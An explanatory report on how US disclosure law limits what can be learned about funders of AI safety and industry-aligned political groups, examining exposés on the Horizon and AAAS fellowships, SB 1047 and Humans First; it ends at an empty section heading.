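# Rival Funding Exposés in the Fight over AI Regulation: AI Safety Groups and Industry-Aligned Groups

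## How can the public find out who funds a political group in the United States?

Since 2023, two camps have been fighting over how the United States should regulate artificial intelligence, and each, with help from journalists, officials and writers, has published accounts of who funds the other. People who publish these exposés usually hope that readers will trust a group's arguments less once they know who funds it. American disclosure law requires some kinds of group to name every large donor but allows others to name none, so how much an exposé can establish depends on which kind of group it covers.

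AI safety groups campaign for rules or limits on advanced AI because they think it carries severe risks, including human extinction. Most want developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while a few want a halt to work on the most capable systems. Congress has been slow to legislate, so many of these groups have focused on state laws. They therefore tend to oppose federal pre-emption, which would block states from making or enforcing their own AI rules, unless it comes with strong federal rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit that gives money to three affiliated election committees, is one of these groups.

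Much of the early money for AI safety groups came from people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. EA began in the late 2000s with a focus on global poverty, and much of the movement later turned to dangers that could end or cripple civilisation, including AI. The largest funder with roots in EA is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Critics of the safety groups often treat its grants as a sign of a co-ordinated campaign, though many people who favour AI regulation have no connection with EA.

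Industry-aligned groups campaign for lighter rules, or for purely federal ones, and have funding from or close ties to technology companies and their investors. They usually argue that fifty different state laws would burden developers, especially small ones, and slow the country down in its competition with China, so they favour federal pre-emption of state law. Their largest election network is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. But companies are not all on one side. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study by the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter campaign finance law, put AI companies' and executives' gifts to political groups before the 2026 midterms at over $180 million. It named the AI developer Anthropic as one of the donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, according to *AI safety PACs should be more transparent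 about who's funding them*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

### What each kind of group must reveal

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not co-ordinate its advertising with them. It must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, within ten days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a year, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. *Uniform reporting of receipts*, a regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires it to report the name, address, occupation and employer of every individual who gives it more than $200, with the date and amount of the gift. In 2026 super PACs file these reports monthly or quarterly, and the FEC puts them online. Super PACs also report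 larger ad purchases separately within 24 or 48 hours, but those reports cover the spending and not the donors behind it.

The donor listed on a super PAC's report can be a company or a nonprofit. In that case, the original source of the money "is not necessarily disclosed," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

The public often cannot trace a political group's money past a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, such a group may make lobbying its main activity and may do some election work, as long as that is not its primary activity. Each year it files Form 990, a public tax return, with a donor schedule called Schedule B. Until 2020, the group had to name its large donors to the IRS on that schedule. A rule that year ended the requirement (Inside Political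 Law, *Reporting donors names to IRS no longer required for certain nonprofits*, 2020). The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) now direct these groups to enter "N/A" in place of each name. The group must still keep the names on file and give them to the IRS if asked. The amount of each large gift stays on the form, and the public can normally see it. The same rule applies to trade associations, which are 501(c)(6) groups of companies in the same line of business. When unnamed donors put money into politics through such groups, people call it dark money.

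A 501(c)(4) sometimes has to name its donors. If it buys ads itself that openly urge voters to elect or defeat a federal candidate, it must file a report once that spending passes $250 on an election in a calendar year, according to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*. In 2018 a federal court struck down a regulation that had let most such groups leave their donors out of these reports. The FEC (2018) then told them to name anyone who had given more than $200 for political purposes. A donor who gives to the group in general can still go unnamed, and *FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, described the commissioners as still debating how to enforce the duty. Relatively little money is spent this way. In the 2024 election cycle, super PACs reported $2.72 billion of independent election spending,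 while people and organisations that were not political committees reported about $86 million (FEC, 2025).

Charities under section 501(c)(3), which include many think tanks and research institutes, may not campaign in elections and may lobby only to a limited extent. They report the names of their large donors to the IRS, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year, but they can remove the names from the public copy. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, must leave the names in. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* lists private foundations and political organisations as exceptions to donor secrecy.

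Donor-advised funds can make the original donor even harder to identify. The donor pays money into an account at a sponsoring charity. According to the IRS, the charity then has legal control of the money, and the donor can only advise on where it should go. A group that receives a grant from the account can correctly list the charity as its donor, so the person who supplied the money may not appear anywhere in the group's tax return, even in the version the IRS holds.

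*Navigating 2026 Compliance* (2026), a guide by the law firm Nossaman, lists a quarterly report on federal lobbying activity and a half-yearly report on political contributions by lobbyists and the organisations that employ them. The quarterly report shows which organisation hired a lobbyist, on what issues and for roughly how much, but it mostly leaves out who funds that organisation.

Paid endorsements are labeled even less consistently. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, expects people who are paid to promote a product to tell their audience, but its guidance concerns commerce, and a post about AI legislation may not promote a product. The FEC requires election ads to carry a notice of who paid for them when a sponsor pays to place them on someone else's website or platform. A social media creator who is paid to give an opinion about AI policy on their own account,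 without mentioning a candidate, can fall outside both sets of rules.

### The same million dollars by two routes

In an invented example, a donor named Dana Reed gives $1 million to Bright Line PAC, a super PAC that files monthly, on May 4, 2026. On the same day, Reed gives another $1 million to Bright Line Action, a 501(c)(4), which gives $1 million to the super PAC two weeks later. The filing dates come from the FEC's *May Monthly Report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties* (2026) and the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*.

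| When the record is due | What a reader sees of the direct gift | What a reader sees of the gift through the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| June 20, 2026 (47 days after Reed's gifts) | Dana Reed, $1,000,000, with her occupation and employer | Bright Line Action, $1,000,000 |
| Mid-May 2027 (about a year after) | Nothing new | On Bright Line Action's Form 990: "N/A", $1,000,000 |
| Mid-November 2027 (about 18 months after) | Nothing new | The same entry, if Bright Line Action took the automatic six-month extension |

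A voter in November 2026 can therefore find Reed's first million in a few minutes but cannot find out that the second also came from Reed. The tax return comes out long after the election and adds only that someone gave Bright Line Action a million dollars. A reader might guess that this money went on to the super PAC, but even guessing would be hard with a real group that received dozens of large gifts.

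Reporting schedules can temporarily hide direct gifts too. The last report before the November 3, 2026, election covered money that super PACs received through October 14. A gift made on October 15 stayed out of the public record until the next report, due on December 3.

In the AI dispute, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors had passed indirectly, through Public First Action, to its super PACs. Routing money this way is common and can be lawful. It may break the federal ban on giving in another person's name if a donor gives to a nonprofit purely so that it will pass the money on, but proving this would require an investigation.

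The FEC currently cannot enforce campaign finance law because it needs four commissioners to act and has two. Its staff still collect and publish reports, but the agency has been unable to open investigations or issue fines since May 2025, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), and its backlog of enforcement cases doubled in a year to 307. On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee advanced two nominees who would restore the quorum, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The AI election groups therefore filed all their reports for the 2026 midterms with an agency that could publish them but do little about omissions.

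### Donors, payees and voluntary disclosure

The Reed example concerns donor disclosure, which identifies who gave a group its money. Separate rules govern payee disclosure, which identifies whom the group paid, and these are much stricter for nonprofits. A 501(c)(4) that names none of its donors must still list on its Form 990 each domestic organisation to which it granted more than $5,000, according to the accountants' guide *Tax Brief*. It must also list its five highest-paid contractors, if each received more than $100,000, according to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VII*. Super PACs itemise their payments once a payee has received more than $200 in a year, according to *FEC Form 3X Explained*, a guide for PAC treasurers from the software company ISPolitical.

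Researchers may be able to identify a charity's undisclosed funder from the funder's own tax return, which has to list the grant. This method fails when the funder is an individual, who files no public return, and it gives an incomplete answer when the funder is the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. Lists of payees are also incomplete, because they generally include only the first firm in a chain of payments. If a super PAC hires a marketing agency and the agency pays twenty social media creators, the super PAC's report lists the agency but not the creators.

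Groups and donors can also disclose more than the law requires. Coefficient Giving publishes a searchable database of its grants, with recipients, amounts and purposes. Anthropic disclosed its gift to Public First Action, although the nonprofit had no general duty to name Anthropic as a donor. Public First Action declined to discuss its other donors with Transformer. A grant that a critic presents as a discovery may therefore have been on the funder's website for years, while another group may comply with every disclosure rule without the public knowing who funds it. Unlike a compulsory list, a voluntary one includes only what its publisher chooses.

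### How investigators work around the gaps

Investigators usually start by searching foundations' tax returns and published grant databases for the group's name, then add up the grants by year. This is the most reliable of the common methods because it gives amounts and dates, but it finds only donors who leave such records. The total can also be too high if it counts the same money twice, once when a foundation gives to an intermediary and again when the intermediary passes it on.

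Where no grant record exists, researchers can look for signs that two organisations are really one operation, including signs in their websites' code. Many sites contain a short identifier that sends visitor data to a particular analytics or advertising account. If two supposedly unrelated sites have the same identifier, the same person or firm probably manages both, though that could be either a hidden sponsor or a web designer hired by both organisations.

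Official filings can also provide clues about who is behind a group. State incorporation papers typically give an address and an agent, and often the names of directors or officers. A super PAC's registration form lists its treasurer, record keeper, bank, website and any affiliated committees. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push* used state and FEC records to investigate Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) that promotes President Trump's AI agenda and had announced plans to spend $100 million. State records showed that Charles Gantt, an officer of the group, filed to dissolve it on April 29, 2026 and revoked the filing 11 minutes later. FEC records showed that the next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, a committee that had him as treasurer and had listed the same website as the nonprofit. The reporter also looked for donations from the nonprofit to other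 committees and for its ads on Meta and Google, and found none.

A spokesperson for Innovation Council Action replied that its spending and structure had never been tied to that PAC. The shared website and officer make it hard to believe that the two had nothing to do with each other. But one treasurer often serves many committees, and none of the records showed money moving between the two or listed a donor to either.

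## Who paid for the AI advisers working in Congress?

In the autumn of 2023, several senators working on AI legislation had specialists in their offices whose salaries came from outside Congress. Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, traced the money in two exposés. In October he reported that one group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work and is now called Coefficient Giving. In December he traced another group's funding partly to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. In two cases, advisers from both groups worked in the same senator's office.

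Congress has borrowed staff like this for decades. For about 50 years, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has paid for scientists to work in Congress and federal agencies. TechCongress, a nonprofit that a former House staffer founded in 2015, had placed 140 technologists in congressional offices by February 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). These fellows typically stay for a year or two.

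Congressional offices want AI advisers because they have few experts of their own. In the 1990s Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed. A replacement might now cost about $100 million a year, according to an estimate in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, and few politicians want to argue for more congressional staff.

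### Horizon and the licensing theory

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on October 13, 2023, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and helps them find posts in government and think tanks.

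He found current or former Horizon fellows in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal, and at the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the main allies of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, on AI legislation. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, or at think tanks such as the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

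Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Its grants to the think tanks were much larger, including $97 million to CSET since 2019 and more than $15 million to RAND in 2023. Opponents of the safety groups later described this network as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

The critics Bordelon cited feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also worried about licensing, which would require companies to get the government's permission to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed this. Raji expected that only a few companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench leaders such as OpenAI and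 Anthropic.

Both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. One of its senior staff, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. The theory was that Open Philanthropy paid advisers who would help write licensing rules that would protect companies in which its donor and staff had an interest.

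The ties are well documented, but the evidence for the rest of the theory is weaker. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had received no shares for its OpenAI grant and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones, though Politico reported that many experts disagreed. The two companies differed on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June.

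Bordelon also had little evidence that fellows were working on licensing. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI, and the senator's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Photographs showed two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on policy related to a 2022 law on computer chips and science. The fellows had access to people writing AI bills, but Bordelon did not identify any provision that they had written or changed.

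His best evidence of someone promoting licensing was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study AI risks, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the proposal was not yet final and that funders could not influence its analysis. The email is good evidence that an expert at a think tank with Open Philanthropy money was quietly promoting licensing in Congress, but it does little to show that the money changed his mind, because he was already a well-known effective altruist. Open Philanthropy may simply have funded an institution whose experts agreed with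 it.

### Was the Horizon money hidden?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the source of the fellows' support. Fortune (2023) went further, saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence across Washington.

Open Philanthropy published a grant page for the 2022 fellows that listed the total, $2,869,940, and each fellow's name and host organisation. It also published short biographies of all 15. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. The average cost per fellow was about $191,000, including training and grants to some hosts. Bordelon took some of his details about later fellows from Horizon's own website.

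Some important facts were not public. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The information that was public was on the two organizations' websites, where a voter in Heinrich's state would have had little reason to look.

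Horizon's replies about how it chose fellows deserve more scepticism. Zwetsloot said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But when Open Philanthropy advertised the first fellowships in 2021, on a forum for effective altruists, it sought "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral concern. In its next advertisement, for fellows starting in 2023, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

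An applicant could share those priorities without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, and according to a programme document that Bordelon found, fellows need not hold any particular worldview. But a funder that selects people partly because they agree with its priorities has less need to tell them what to think later.

Levine said Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, because Horizon's founders had run the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy before setting up their own organisation. Open Philanthropy's original programme page gives a somewhat different impression. According to the page, outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications" and any renewal would need Open Philanthropy's agreement. The "us" may have meant the consultants, but applicants would have thought they were applying to Open Philanthropy.

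### The AAAS fellows

Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on a "rapid response cohort" of AI fellows at AAAS. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that its next regular class of fellows would arrive too late to help Congress with AI. AAAS agreed to a special group, and Mundie asked friends who ran technology companies to help pay for it. By October, the fellows were working for Heinrich, Rounds, Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly, and the Senate Banking Committee.

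Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI said he had not acted on its behalf. Microsoft declined to comment. The arrangement was unusual for AAAS, which gets most of its fellowship money from the federal government, foundations and nonprofits. Google and OpenAI said they had never given AAAS a grant before.

| | Horizon (October report) | AAAS (December report) |
|---|---|---|
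| Fellows | More than a dozen, with current or former fellows in six congressional offices | Six, all in Senate offices |
| Money | Nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy for the 2022 group; later spending not disclosed | About 35% from the five companies and $150,000 from Horizon; total not reported |
| Who chose the fellows | Open Philanthropy's programme at first, then Horizon | AAAS, which said that the companies had no say |
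| Who chose the offices | Fellows and offices chose each other, with introductions from the programme | AAAS said that the companies had no say |
| What was already known | Open Philanthropy had published the 2022 grant and the names of those fellows | AAAS gave Bordelon the companies' names, but he did not report how much it had published earlier |

Bordelon gave no total for the AAAS programme, so it is unclear whether the companies spent more or less per fellow than Open Philanthropy did. The companies had a more direct financial interest in AI rules, since Congress was considering how to regulate their products. But AAAS had an established fellowship programme with safeguards against corporate influence, while Open Philanthropy had created its programme around its own priorities.

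Horizon also gave $150,000 to support the same AAAS fellows that the AI companies were funding. Zwetsloot said the money came from leftover general funds and that Congress urgently needed people who understood AI. The gift suggests that Horizon was not trying to keep rival views out of Congress, but it also fits the critics' view that Open Philanthropy and the AI companies had common interests.

Some effective altruists complained that Politico held them to a harsher standard than it applied to their critics. The October article gives them some grounds. Its headline said that the network "took over Washington", though Bordelon had found its fellows in only six congressional offices. It quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, mocking fears of AI as something out of the film *Terminator*, and included almost none of the technical argument for those fears. Others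 in the movement thought the questions about Anthropic investments, board seats and a marriage were fair.

The December article makes it harder to argue that Bordelon had singled out effective altruists. He described the corporate money as an apparent conflict of interest and again quoted Tim Stretton, an ethics specialist at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Stretton, who had objected in October to AI interests "inserting" staff into Congress, compared the AAAS fellowships to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

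Bordelon offered even less evidence of influence in the AAAS case. The fellows had started only about two months earlier, and he did not connect any of them to a particular bill. An aide to Wyden said the senator set the direction of his office's technology work. The aide also called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for offices that could not afford such experts. Both exposés identified a possible conflict of interest without showing that it had affected legislation.

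### From advisers to an executive order

The clearest case of an Open Philanthropy grantee influencing AI policy involved President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In mid-December 2023, Bordelon reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section that required developers of powerful models to report to the government. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on this reporting in a letter that the committee later published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He added that the order contained all six policy recommendations Alstott had made to Congress a month before it was issued. A RAND spokesperson said only that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

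RAND's help with the order is much better evidence of influence than a fellow's presence in a Senate office. But it does not show that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to write, and Biden's staff were free to reject the drafts.

Cruz had begun asking about outside-paid staff two months before that letter. In July 2024 he asked four federal agencies who was working for them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. His letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, cited the October exposé. He had a strong point about transparency, because agencies did not have to report assignments under the Act to the government's central personnel office.

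But Cruz also claimed more than his sources supported. He wrote that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, and the Senate Commerce Committee used the headline *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. His two main examples were Moskovitz, whose money reached fellows through philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In his letter to RAND, Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company owned or controlled it.

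### What the Washington Examiner added

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered Horizon again on November 6, 2025. Its reporter, Robert Schmad, published a similar exposé the following week about a fellowship for journalists at the Tarbell Center. By then Horizon said it had more than 85 fellows and alumni, and the policy at issue had changed from licensing to export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Many effective altruists and many national security hawks support these controls.

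Schmad found two profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls. One said a fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls". The other described a fellow's research on the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. These profiles link fellows to a specific policy more directly than anything in the 2023 exposés, but they do not show whether the fellows brought the idea with them or were carrying out their hosts' wishes.

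The article also pointed to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The lack of a response is weak evidence that the fellow did, especially since many Republicans had their own reasons to support the policy. Horizon replied that host offices alone decided what its fellows worked on, and that its fellows and donors held a wide range of political views. It had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones.

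By then, tax records partly answered the funding question Zwetsloot had left open in 2023. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon for 2022 to 2024, so this gift made up about 39% of the total. Another $14 million, or about 47%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, so the original donors could be many different people or could include Moskovitz. Horizon may well have had "many donors", as it told the Examiner, but outsiders cannot check how independent of Moskovitz it had become.

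On April 17, 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and later became head of RAND. The newspaper used a freedom of information request to obtain records of how Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan, then a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting chip exports to China. CSET then got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

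The records show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, a colleague from the centre he had founded at Georgetown. Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed it each month for his salary and benefits, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work there. Cruz's letters had described the law as a way for agencies to get talent "at no cost", which was wrong in this case.

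The Washington Examiner did not report any instruction from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy or Anthropic in the documents. Anthropic's appeal to the Trump administration came more than two years after Matheny left the White House, so it is not evidence of why he hired Buchanan. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

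## What did the exposés of AI safety donors find?

The articles about Horizon traced one donor's money into government offices, but other writers have tried to map the whole AI safety movement by listing organisations that warn of an AI catastrophe and adding up the grants to each. They often name two donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Sam Bankman-Fried also gave heavily until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Most of the writers infer that the organisations are co-ordinating with one another or carrying out their donors' plans. Readers can usually check the grants, but the co-ordination is much harder to establish.

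### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has spent years cataloguing groups concerned with "existential risk" from AI, and her map of them is the best known. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described it as covering hundreds of entities, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was "by far" the largest funder. She concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

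Weiss-Blatt put the total at over $1 billion. She explained the figure in a post on X, preserved in *Test Information Space*, an online collection of bookmarks. Two earlier summaries had come to $500 million and $883 million, and each passes $1 billion only with the $665 million she added for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. She did not say in the post how much of the institute's money had been spent.

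She used public data, and most of the dollar figures in later exposés also come from grants that the donors had published themselves. Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, and so does the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps distribute Tallinn's money. "Dark money", a term several of the later writers applied to the network, is the wrong name for a grant when the donor has put its own name, the recipient and the amount online.

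In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X. He blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said "propaganda money" from effective altruists had reshaped the national debate. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

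The poll is poor evidence for this. Opinion in the two countries could differ for many reasons, including China's control of its press, so comparing them cannot show what Americans would think if the donors had spent nothing. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had changed public opinion, the public would probably repeat their arguments more closely. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work to manage them.

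Weiss-Blatt's claim about the organisations is more plausible than Sacks's claim about the public. Many of the groups on her map would be smaller, or might not exist, without Moskovitz's money. But, as with RAND, the donors may have chosen groups that already agreed with them. Those groups can also disagree with one another about policy. Roytburg noted that some EA-aligned groups want a pause in AI development, while Open Philanthropy has concentrated on funding technical research.

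As in the Horizon case, critics suspect that the donors stand to gain financially. Tallinn, like Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the accusation that the movement was promoting rules that would favour the company. Anthropic has said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. By then Sacks had left his post as White House AI czar, but he was still blaming the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for AI's unpopularity.

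### A conflict of interest in California

Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, had used a similar list more than a year before Sacks's post. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that someone had drawn up a list of the bill's EA-affiliated supporters, including groups that Tallinn funded. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to the list by criticizing EA.

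Four days later, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, made the more specific charge that Dan Hendrycks might profit from a bill his own organisation had helped to write. Hendrycks founded and runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. California lets outside organisations formally sponsor bills, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed CAIS's lobbying arm as one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047. Pirate Wires pointed out that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and had launched publicly that week. The bill called for audits of AI developers, and Gray Swan looked well placed to provide the data that auditors would need.

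Gray Swan (2024) confirmed in a July 25 statement that Hendrycks had a stake in the company. It said he would give up the whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. But the company also said that it was not an auditing business and never would be, and that it would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. It took no position on the bill.

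Hendrycks might still have benefited, because a law that made developers take safety more seriously could have increased demand for Gray Swan's other products. The charge was stronger than most of those against EA donors, since it involved one person's own investment and a particular bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported SB 1047, said that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in AI company equity and presented this as proof of his integrity. The amount also suggests that his financial interest was substantial. He announced the divestment about nine weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Hendrycks later took an advisory role at Scale AI for $12 a year and no equity.

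There is less evidence that EA donors were behind the bill. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* reports that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced SB 1047, turned to it for help. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at CAIS, said it had set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Open Philanthropy's money had helped build an organisation that a senator would consult, but on this account Wiener approached CAIS first.

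Supporters of SB 1047 found a similar conflict of interest among the bill's opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the bill in Fortune, and members of Congress cited her when they announced their opposition. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that neither her article nor their statements mentioned her billion-dollar AI start-up. The start-up's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill.

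### Humans First

The most detailed exposé also focused on CAIS. In March 2026 a new campaign group, Humans First, began holding public meetings where it urged politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors. It called itself nonpartisan. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its progressive wing.

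Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of how the group began, though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. In 2025, Joe Allen, who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, met Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the managing director of CAIS. Allen says they started discussing a new organisation that summer. In January 2026, Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated it in California. CAIS staff also asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who runs another AI safety group, to suggest a leader for the conservative half, and he recommended Kremer.

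Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer who publishes The Dossier, made the connection public. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* identified Zhang and Agarwal as the incorporators of Humans First and reported that they worked at CAIS, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Schachtel added that the group's website did not mention them, and that two months after founding it they had incorporated a companion organisation for lobbying. He called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a popular movement to win conservative support for AI regulation.

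Sacks shared the article on a Tuesday evening in March, while about 75 people attended a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, he called the group "a censorship power play", and his post received more than 21 million views. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops advanced models, shared it early the next morning and called the article "troubling".

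Allen told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged", and that anyone who tried to tell him what to say would fail. CAIS also rejected Schachtel's account, writing on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." But Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First, confirmed that CAIS had incubated the group and given it a start-up loan. He said Humans First would repay the loan after raising donations from individuals.

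A month after the church meeting, Humans First gave up on bipartisanship and relaunched as a group for "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as its chair. It said its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said the original plan had been "a great idea" in theory, but that the left and the right worked too differently. According to Transformer, attacks from Trump's allies also played a significant part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan group, left.

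### What the Humans First records support

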